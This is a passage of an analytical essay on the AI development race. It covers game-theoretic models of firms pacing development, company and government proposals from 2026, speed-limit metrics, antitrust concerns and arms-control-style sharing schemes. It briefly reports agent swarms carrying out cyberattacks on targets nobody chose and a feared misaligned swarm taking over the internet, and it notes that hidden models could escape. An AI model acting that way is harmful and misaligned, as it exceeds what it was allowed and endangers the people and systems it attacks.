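The values are multiples of a firm's current yearly profit. Between the two boundaries, the firms are in a trust dilemma. Both prefer pacing, but a firm that is level with its rival can't remove the danger by slowing down alone, because the rival alone would still get ahead of safety. A leader that slows down can keep everyone safe only until the rival catches up. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down against a rival that never will loses only about 1.5% of its expected payoff, but that is enough to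 make it race.

Pacing is hardest for the firm in the lead. It has to advance its models no faster than safety improves, or stop if they are already ahead of safety, while its rival catches up at full speed. If safety is far behind, the leader would have to wait so long that it prefers to keep racing whatever the danger. Firms that want to pace therefore need to start before their models are far beyond what they can control.

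### What makes pacing easier

Faster safety work lowers both boundaries, because firms give up less growth to keep level with it. If safety work moved at 80% of racing speed instead of 50%, the boundaries in the example would fall to 2% and 8%. Greater danger also favours pacing. Patience does too if the danger grows over time, because patient firms give more weight to the larger later risks.

Better safety research doesn't fully solve the problem, however. If risk grows steadily with the gap between AI capabilities and safety, firms can get stuck in a race even when safety advances almost as fast as capabilities. This is because the gap then widens so slowly that racing adds little danger.

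Higher stakes don't necessarily favour racing in this model. If all profits were ten times as large, the firms' choices wouldn't change, because a disaster would also destroy ten times as much. Racing becomes more attractive when profits depend more strongly on capability. If racing raised a firm's own profit by 80% a year and lowered its rival's by 60%, the boundaries would double to 10% and 40%, and a 6% risk would no longer be enough to sustain pacing.

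### Why hidden models make restraint harder

Developers usually have stronger models than the ones they have released, so Fudenberg and Koh add a delay before a firm can see what its rival has built. A firm that secretly breaks a pacing arrangement can race for the whole delay before its rival responds, and it keeps the lead it gained. In the example, four months of undetected racing puts the firm two months ahead permanently.

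The last column of the table shows the results of applying Fudenberg and Koh's formula to the example. When the risk is 6% a year, pacing breaks down if firms can hide their progress for more than about four months. When the risk is 10%, firms fear a renewed race more, so pacing can continue even if they can hide their progress for almost two years. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance to outside evaluators who work inside the company.

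Fudenberg and Koh's model leaves out a good deal. It has only two firms, both know how large the risk is, and safety improves at the same rate whatever they spend on it. No firm can win outright, so the model excludes actors who hope that a lead will bring a decisive strategic advantage. In the version with hidden AI models, an AI model poses no danger until its release, though in reality it could escape or do damage inside the company first. The model is also too pessimistic in one respect, because its firms count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if firms also cared about harm to everyone else.

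### What the companies offered in 2026

| Date | Proposal | What its backers promised | Who could check | Did it touch speed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | Employees' statement | Nothing themselves, but they asked the US government for help | Nobody | It sought the tools for a slowdown |
| September 12 | Amodei's essay | Anthropic would admit permanent outside evaluators | The evaluators | It proposed limits for the industry to work out |
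| September 29 | White House accord | Safety controls, audits and board oversight | An outside auditor | No |
| November 30 | Altman and Brockman's essay | They would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control | No named outsider | It proposed shared limits on capability |
| December 4 | Kaplan's reply | Anthropic's data, and help with common measures | Evaluators inside companies | It examined how to measure a limit |

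By September, 1,386 people from AI companies had signed the July statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included people in charge of the work they wanted to be able to slow, such as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

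The signatories promised nothing, but a public list of names can still be useful in a trust dilemma. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because it helped establish "common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". A developer that knows its rivals are also worried has more reason to think they would join a slowdown, though it still can't tell whether they would stick to one.

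In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went further and gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned swarm could take over much of the internet.

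Amodei called for evaluators with employee-like access to every frontier company, then limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting evaluators. Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting model training" and that progress would still seem fast.

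Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, reported that Altman and Musk supported Dario Amodei's call the same day. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon did too. Their support mattered because Amodei wanted the whole industry to slow down, but the only commitment in his essay was that Anthropic would let evaluators in.

These evaluators could supply the openness that the firms Fudenberg and Koh describe need, but only if rivals learn something from them. Anthropic kept most of METR's best evidence from being published to avoid helping competitors. An evaluator could avoid this problem by reporting only whether a company had kept to an agreed pace, but companies would first have to agree on one.

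At the White House, competing companies agreed to safety checks but not to slow down. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page document signed by President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The signatories agreed that developers should monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking. An internal team and then an independent auditor should check those controls, and a board committee should make sure the company fixes any problems.

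The accord created no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Outside audits could catch careless work, and the companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. But the accord didn't limit speed, so a company could pass every audit while developing AI as fast as it liked.

### Could companies measure a speed limit?

Companies that agree to limit AI progress need a way to measure it. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text after the first and largest stage of its training, so lower is better. Developers usually track its logarithm, called loss. Under the proposal, each developer would adopt common limits on loss and other measures, and would not pass a limit until it could monitor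 its models well enough.

Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures even though they would help competitors. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 for the models that began to solve open mathematical problems. A limit set at a specific loss below 0.76 would at least be definite.

Eight days later, Altman and Brockman put the idea more broadly in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, explains that the limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people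 become more capable.

In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on Altman and Brockman's essay, Downes (2026) called this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh if developers must meet a fixed safety standard before they loosen a limit, unless each developer can decide for itself that it has met the standard. Altman and Brockman didn't name anyone outside the companies who would decide.

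Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but doubted that a limit on loss would be enough by itself. Each company tests its models on its own private code, so a loss of 0.80 at one company may not mean the same as 0.80 at another. Loss also doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, near 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on an index of overall capability. Kaplan warned that developers who reached a limit on loss would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

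Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated the effect of such a limit. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same applied to the leading closed models, a limit on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, that would be slow enough only if safety advanced at about half of racing speed or faster. Ivanov isn't sure that the estimate applies to closed models, especially if a limit led developers to work harder on everything it didn't cover.

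Companies could instead limit the computing power they use for training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who isn't sure perplexity is the right measure but prefers it to computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration comes from using computing power more efficiently. A workable limit would probably combine several measures, with an outsider running the same tests on every company's models.

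### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

Critics suspect that the leading companies want rules that keep competitors out. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting Amodei decide how to slow it. When Amodei published his essay, Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. It might well have wanted a slowdown that preserved its lead.

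Whether pacing protects the leader depends on what the rule restricts. A cap on capability would restrict the most advanced company first and let the others catch up, while a rule that made every company grow at the same slow rate would preserve the leader's advantage. Expensive audits could also keep small companies out, though lawmakers can exempt them, as California did when it applied the strictest parts of its AI law only to large developers. Amodei supports common limits in his essay but doesn't settle on which kind, so Karpf's suspicion is reasonable, but it supports having someone else write the rule.

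Competition law is a more practical obstacle. In the contest models, rivals always gain if they all agree to spend less, whether or not their product is dangerous. An agreement to slow down for safety can therefore look like a cartel's agreement to save money on research. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the companies settled.

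A safety motive may not protect companies from antitrust law if they agree to slow down. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that engineers had to avoid competing on price because cheap work could be unsafe. Companies also can't count on officials' tacit approval to protect them. In 1940 the court ruled that oil companies could not excuse price-fixing by showing that officials had known about it and gone along with it. A president's signature on a voluntary accord may therefore give AI companies little protection if they later agree to delay their products.

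Amodei acknowledges that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Congress could exempt specific safety agreements, or set the limit itself so that companies didn't need to agree on one. Companies could also slow down separately. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms need no contract because each keeps its pace down as long as it sees the other doing so. American law generally allows a company to take its rivals' behaviour into account in its own decisions. But if companies announced identical limits after private meetings, a court might infer that they had made a deal.

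### What about rivals abroad?

A slowdown among American companies would give Chinese developers a chance to catch up. Suppose China is seven months behind, which is Epoch AI's average, and keeps developing at full speed. If American companies slow to half speed, China catches up after 14 months. By then the Americans have made seven months' worth of progress, so they have gained seven months for safety work. Slowing down more would let China catch up sooner but gain no more time, because the Chinese would set the pace from then on.

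Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. The average American lead of seven months is too short to allow that much extra time, which may be one reason Anthropic also campaigns for tighter chip controls and a lead of 12 to 24 months. He argues that coordination would let developers do safety work without giving up the American lead in AI. That could be true if Chinese progress depends heavily on copying American models, because Chinese developers would then slow down too. If it doesn't, a long slowdown would need China's cooperation through some kind of agreement between states.

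Foreign competition is a better argument against a long slowdown than against a short one, because companies could give up a few months of their lead and still be ahead. Foreign competition is not an argument against giving outside evaluators access, as long as they keep what they learn secret.

### Have executives become more cautious?

Executives have made some sacrifices. The Rupture Brief reports that Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI". That is OpenAI's own account, but it fits the company's decision to slow Astra's release for extra safety tests. OpenAI and Anthropic also published loss figures that they would once have kept from each other. Companies that cared only about appearances could have chosen steps that required less sacrifice.

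But the industry as a whole hasn't visibly slowed down. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR report from November 20, found that public models were quickly getting better at skills useful for AI research, and that these skills were becoming harder to measure. Models released in November may owe much to work done before September, so this doesn't prove that the promises were empty. But spending shows no sign of a slowdown either. The four biggest technology companies raised their 2026 investment forecasts during the year, including Google and Meta, which signed the White House accord. Brockman also signed the accord and co-wrote the November proposal, while helping to fund Leading the Future's campaign for light regulation.

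Some employees are openly alarmed. In personal comments on *Pacing the Frontier*, Leo Gao of OpenAI called the race deadly and wrote that nobody was willing to stop alone. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, worried that efforts to reduce the risks might not keep up with development. Murphy reported that an Anthropic employee resigned days before Amodei's essay and said that industry leaders were "gambling with our lives".

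A worried company could keep its strongest AI system in-house without slowing development, because it can still use the system to build the next one. Holding a system back also lengthens the period in which rivals can't see what the company has, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, that delay makes pacing break down. If cautious companies stop releasing their strongest systems, they will need to show outsiders more of their internal work, or rivals could mistake their caution for a secret attempt to get ahead.

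Rising stakes have probably made executives somewhat more willing to restrain themselves, and much more willing to say so. The change seems to come from greater fear of disaster, since the potential rewards have been growing for years without having this effect. If the companies are in a trust dilemma, these public statements may make each more confident that the others would also slow down. So far, executives have accepted delays that they chose and could end whenever they liked, but none has given an outsider the power to delay their company's next model.

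## Could states limit or share the prize?

States can make a contest over AGI less dangerous by limiting what each may build, or by sharing the gains so that losers are less badly off. Limits have worked when rivals could detect each other's cheating and no one had to accept a hopeless position. Sharing could greatly weaken the reasons to race for wealth, but it does much less to restrain a state that hopes to dominate everyone else, because that state might not hand over the promised share if it won. By early December 2026, the American and Chinese governments had agreed to talk and to warn each other about accidents, but not to slow development or share the gains.

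### Battleships in 1922 and atomic bombs in 1946

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battle fleets of five countries. Britain and the United States could each keep 525,000 tons of battleships, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. They agreed to build almost no new battleships for ten years and scrapped many that they had or were building.

The treaty had no inspectors, but a battleship took about three years to build, in a shipyard that foreigners could watch, so rivals would have had plenty of time to respond to cheating. Smaller violations, such as a slightly overweight cruiser, were easier to hide but didn't change the balance of power. When the Italian cruiser Gorizia docked for repairs at Gibraltar in 1936, the British discovered that it was over the treaty's limit of 10,000 tons.

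Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan had to accept a smaller fleet than Britain or the United States. It wanted 70% of the American tonnage and settled for 60%, as American codebreakers had expected from reading its telegrams. In return, Britain and the United States promised not to fortify most of their islands in the western Pacific, which left Japan strong in its own waters. The United States could have outbuilt everyone, but Congress didn't want to pay for it. The treaty held for more than a decade, although navies spent some of the savings on cruisers, whose numbers it didn't limit. Many Japanese officers resented the ratio, and at the end of 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave.

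In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch presented a far more ambitious plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity in the world, from mines to reactors. It would inspect every country, and no great power could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first.

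Under Baruch's plan, Stalin would have had to open a closed country to foreign inspectors, stop his own bomb project and trust the Americans to disarm later. Even then, the Americans would have known how to build a bomb and the Soviets would not. But the Americans had good reason to want inspections first, because a few hidden Soviet bombs would have been a great advantage once the United States had none. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan at the end of 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it failed without Soviet consent.

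An agreement on AGI would partly resemble both cases. As in 1922, no country has a monopoly, since Chinese developers are only months behind. But if AGI could bring a decisive strategic advantage, a little cheating could be as dangerous as a few hidden bombs.

### What could inspectors check?

Only a few factories can make the best AI chips. A site with 100,000 GPUs uses well over 100 megawatts of electricity, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes. Satellites can therefore spot its power lines and cooling equipment, but it's much harder to tell what the chips are doing.

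| What an agreement might limit | What outsiders could check | How a state might cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Number of advanced chips | The output and sales of a few factories | Smuggle chips, or hide some before the count |
| Large data centres | Satellite images and electricity use | Spread the chips over many small sites |
| Size of a training run | Records from the chips | Use chips that inspectors don't know about |
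| Research on better methods | Very little | Carry on in private |
| Military use of a finished model | Very little without access to secret networks | Use a civilian model |

Chips could supply some of the evidence. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save snapshots of the model they are training. The developer would later show inspectors how it had trained the model, and the inspectors would check that following this account reproduced the snapshots. This could confirm the size of a training run, but only on chips the inspectors knew about.

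A limit on computing power also becomes looser over time. Suppose better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability each year. After three years, a training run at the limit would produce a model that once needed eight times the limit, so governments would have to keep tightening it. Reinforcement learning makes the limit harder to enforce, because much of it consists of a model producing answers, as it does for customers. A data centre could therefore switch from serving customers to training with little outward sign.

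### A cartel of states and companies

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control because military and civilian AI look alike and are both built into much else a country does. Nuclear inspectors can visit a power station without learning much about the country's other weapons, but inspectors checking what an AI model is for might need to see its algorithms, training data and uses, which could expose military weaknesses and trade secrets.

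This argument is strongest against limits on how states use AI. It is weaker against limits on the size of training runs, because inspectors can count chips without examining a model, much as naval attachés could count battleships without knowing how the guns were aimed.

Vaynman and Volpe propose keeping military AI recognisably different from civilian AI, rather than limiting AI itself. They point out that in the 1960s the superpowers deployed nuclear missiles and space rockets in similar ways. By the 1970s the missiles were in hardened underground silos, while the space rockets stayed above ground, so outsiders could tell them apart. A cartel of leading states and AI companies could create such differences deliberately, for example by requiring military AI to carry a digital watermark, run on separate hardware and give reasons that auditors could follow. Countries outside the cartel would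 have to adopt the same standards to get its military AI.

Companies might join the cartel for commercial reasons. American chemical makers took part in the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because staying out could have cost them $600 million a year. Governments are also big customers for AI, and could choose to buy only from companies that followed the cartel's rules.

A watermark can show that a system is military, but a state that wanted a secret weapon could leave the watermark out, so its absence doesn't show that a system is civilian. The cartel also wouldn't slow the race to AGI, since its members could train civilian models as fast as they liked. Vaynman and Volpe accept that the cartel could work only if cheaters couldn't keep a secret lead for long or gain much from it, and if the first state to reach AGI couldn't use it to eliminate its rivals. Under those conditions, states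 would have much less to fear from each other's AGI even without a cartel.

### What if the loser got a share?

Suppose two states compete in a Tullock contest. If winning is worth 100 and losing is worth nothing, each spends 25. Now suppose the loser receives something worth 40, such as access to the winner's AI, while the winner still gets 100. The gap between winning and losing falls from 100 to 60, so each state spends 15, and their combined spending falls from 50 to 30.

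If the winner has to pay the 40 out of its 100, it keeps 60 and the loser gets 40. Winning is then worth only 20 more than losing, so each state spends 5. Each can expect 45 on average after subtracting what it spends, compared with 25 if they share nothing. Equally matched rivals should therefore both want to agree on sharing in advance.

If only countries with AGI projects qualify for a share, other countries have a reason to start their own. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 avoided this mistake by promising help with civilian nuclear technology to countries that gave up nuclear weapons.

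### Promising to give away a windfall

A windfall clause is a promise by AI developers to donate a large part of any enormous profits they make to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds one to Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race in which developers skimp on safety. In the earlier example, a reckless follower forced the leader to accept a 70% risk of disaster.

Suppose each company values a dollar donated by the winner as much as 60 cents of its own profit. If the winner must donate half its profits, the follower gains less by overtaking, so the leader can be more careful and the risk falls to 52%. If the winner must donate 80%, the risk disappears. The leader is then better off too, because it is certain to survive and get 68% of the prize's value, counting what the donations are worth to it, rather than having a 30% chance of surviving to enjoy the whole prize.

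Companies have more reason to join when the race is more dangerous. In this example, the leader can gain from a suitable clause if it values a donated dollar at 23 cents or more. If the race were already 90% safe, that minimum would be 47 cents. A leader so far ahead that it can already take every precaution gains nothing by joining. The clause could take effect only after every competitor had signed, to stop companies from leaving the sacrifice to others.

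The model assumes that companies can divide the prize like money. That is reasonable for profits, but much less so for military power.

### Buying a share of a rival's success

Bostrom's open global investment model would share the gains through ownership. Foreign governments and their citizens could buy shares in an American AGI company, up to perhaps 20% for any one country. Countries that accepted a common framework for responsible AI might be allowed to buy shares with extra voting rights.

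Shared ownership could reduce racing by narrowing the gap between winning and losing. Suppose the United States and China each own 20% of the other's leading company, and the winning company is worth 100 and the losing one nothing. The winning country gets 80 and the other gets 20, so the gap falls from 100 to 60.

But dividends wouldn't protect China if the United States refused to sell it the best AI. Bostrom expects capable rivals to keep their own projects for this reason, though perhaps smaller or less urgent ones. AGI could make two countries rich, but only one can be the most powerful in the world, and Bostrom notes that some actors care about their relative position as well as their wealth.

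### Taxing cooperation to pay for safety

Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, proposes a matchmaker that would help AI labs find profitable ways to share computing power, data and ideas. Because such deals speed up AI, the matchmaker would charge a tax equal to the extra danger and spend the money on alignment research, which tries to make AI do what people want. None of the money would go to the losers of the race. Labs would join voluntarily, which Kapelko sees as a major advantage because windfall clauses and penalties for unsafe AI need an enforcer and there is no world government.

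The proposal builds on Tan's model of the "suicide region", the range of prizes for which rivals deploy AGI even though they expect to end up worse off. Kapelko proves that the fees would eventually eliminate this region if the safety research they paid for didn't also make AI more capable. If too much of that research did, more deals wouldn't solve the problem.

Another difficulty is that the fee rises with the size of the possible catastrophe. If a catastrophe would cost far more than the labs are worth, the fee could exceed everything the labs gain by cooperating. They would then make no deals, and the matchmaker would have no money for research. American and Chinese labs are also unlikely to share chips while their governments are fighting over chips.

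In Kapelko's version of Tan's formulas, sharing the prize directly could also remove the rivals' reason to hurry. In the earlier example, each rival wanted to go first once the prize exceeded 12.5. If the loser gets 40% of the prize, that threshold rises to 62.5, so at a prize of 50 each would rather let the other go first.

### Would the winner pay?

Most of these promises have to be kept only after someone has won. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* acknowledges that a company with a windfall might gain enough power to disrupt legal proceedings against it. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could simply refuse to keep its promise.

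Suppose again that the winner owes the loser 40 out of 100, but each state thinks there is only a 50% chance that the winner will pay. The winner then expects to keep 80 and the loser expects to get 20, so the prize is 60 instead of 20, and each state spends 15 instead of 5. If nobody expects payment, the prize returns to 100. A belief that AGI will bring dominance therefore raises spending in two ways, by making winning more valuable and by making the promise to share less believable.

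States can make promises to share AGI harder to break by sharing control of the hardware before anyone has won. Bostrom suggests putting some of an AGI company's data centres in other countries, which could seize them if the United States broke its promises. Several governments might also hold keys that, used together, could disable important hardware. These safeguards would be less effective if the state that broke its promises were strong enough to take the data centres back.

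In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller observes that rewards tend to work best when they depend on the other side's continued good behaviour. But a winner that no longer needs anything from the loser can stop providing rewards. The most useful things to share may therefore be means of self-defence, such as tools for protecting power grids and military networks. A country that had checked these tools for hidden flaws and could run them itself would depend less on the winner's goodwill.

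### Diplomacy in 2026

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the new working groups could keep problems from escalating. According to ChinaTechNews's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

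The alert channel may be useful, but two days before the leaders met again, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not say who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

Trump and Xi held their next meeting in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than a 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Compliance would be very hard to check, since an outsider can't easily tell whether an officer made a decision or just approved a machine's suggestion. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at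 Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader but vague agreement on "minimum guardrails".

The United States tightened its chip export restrictions just before the meeting, according to BigGo Finance, and analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) count the new curbs among the main threats to better relations. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety, EconoTimes reports in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi may be sincerely worried about safety, but a cap on capability would also restrict the leading American developers before it restricted Chinese ones.

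Other governments have tried to agree on common standards. France, Canada and four other countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, together with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) promises a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and managing their risks, but sets no deadlines and no shared limits on risk. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA considers the declaration too weak.

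On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. The Baruch Plan failed at the UN because one of the two most important countries rejected it, and Trump's opposition to global rules could cause this proposal to fail too.

These measures don't limit how fast anyone develops AI or require anyone to share the gains, but they may be a first step. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed their first agreement to limit long-range missiles nine years later, in 1972. If AGI is close, governments may have less time than that to agree on limits for AI.

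### Do higher stakes make agreement easier?

As in the RAND model, states have more reason to show restraint when the shared danger grows, but a larger prize makes cheating more tempting, so inspectors have to catch it sooner.

Sharing the prize can give states more time to notice cheating. When countries choose repeatedly and first place is worth 200 and second place 20, a country gains by cheating if the chance that AGI arrives before its rival notices is above 22%. If the winner has to give the loser 40, first place is worth 160 and second place 60, and a country gains by cheating only if that chance is above 40%. A treaty that limits development is therefore easier to enforce if it also shares the gains.

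The chance of agreement also depends on timing. Early in a race, neither side knows who will win, so both could gain by agreeing to share, but the danger may seem remote. Later the danger may be obvious, but a leader far ahead has little reason to share, and a follower may refuse limits that keep it behind. The best chance may come while the rivals are still close, after an accident bad enough to frighten both governments but not to cripple either. The Cuban missile crisis led the superpowers to agree within a year on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests.

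China would need to believe that it could be safe in second place, or that the agreement left it a fair chance of coming first. The United States would need to believe that it could detect cheating before it lost its lead. Both beliefs are reasonable if AGI brings large but ordinary advantages. But if both governments conclude that the first country to build superintelligence will rule the world, they will have little reason to trust a promise to share. They would then need limits that each could verify before the other gained a decisive lead, and current inspection methods can't guarantee that.
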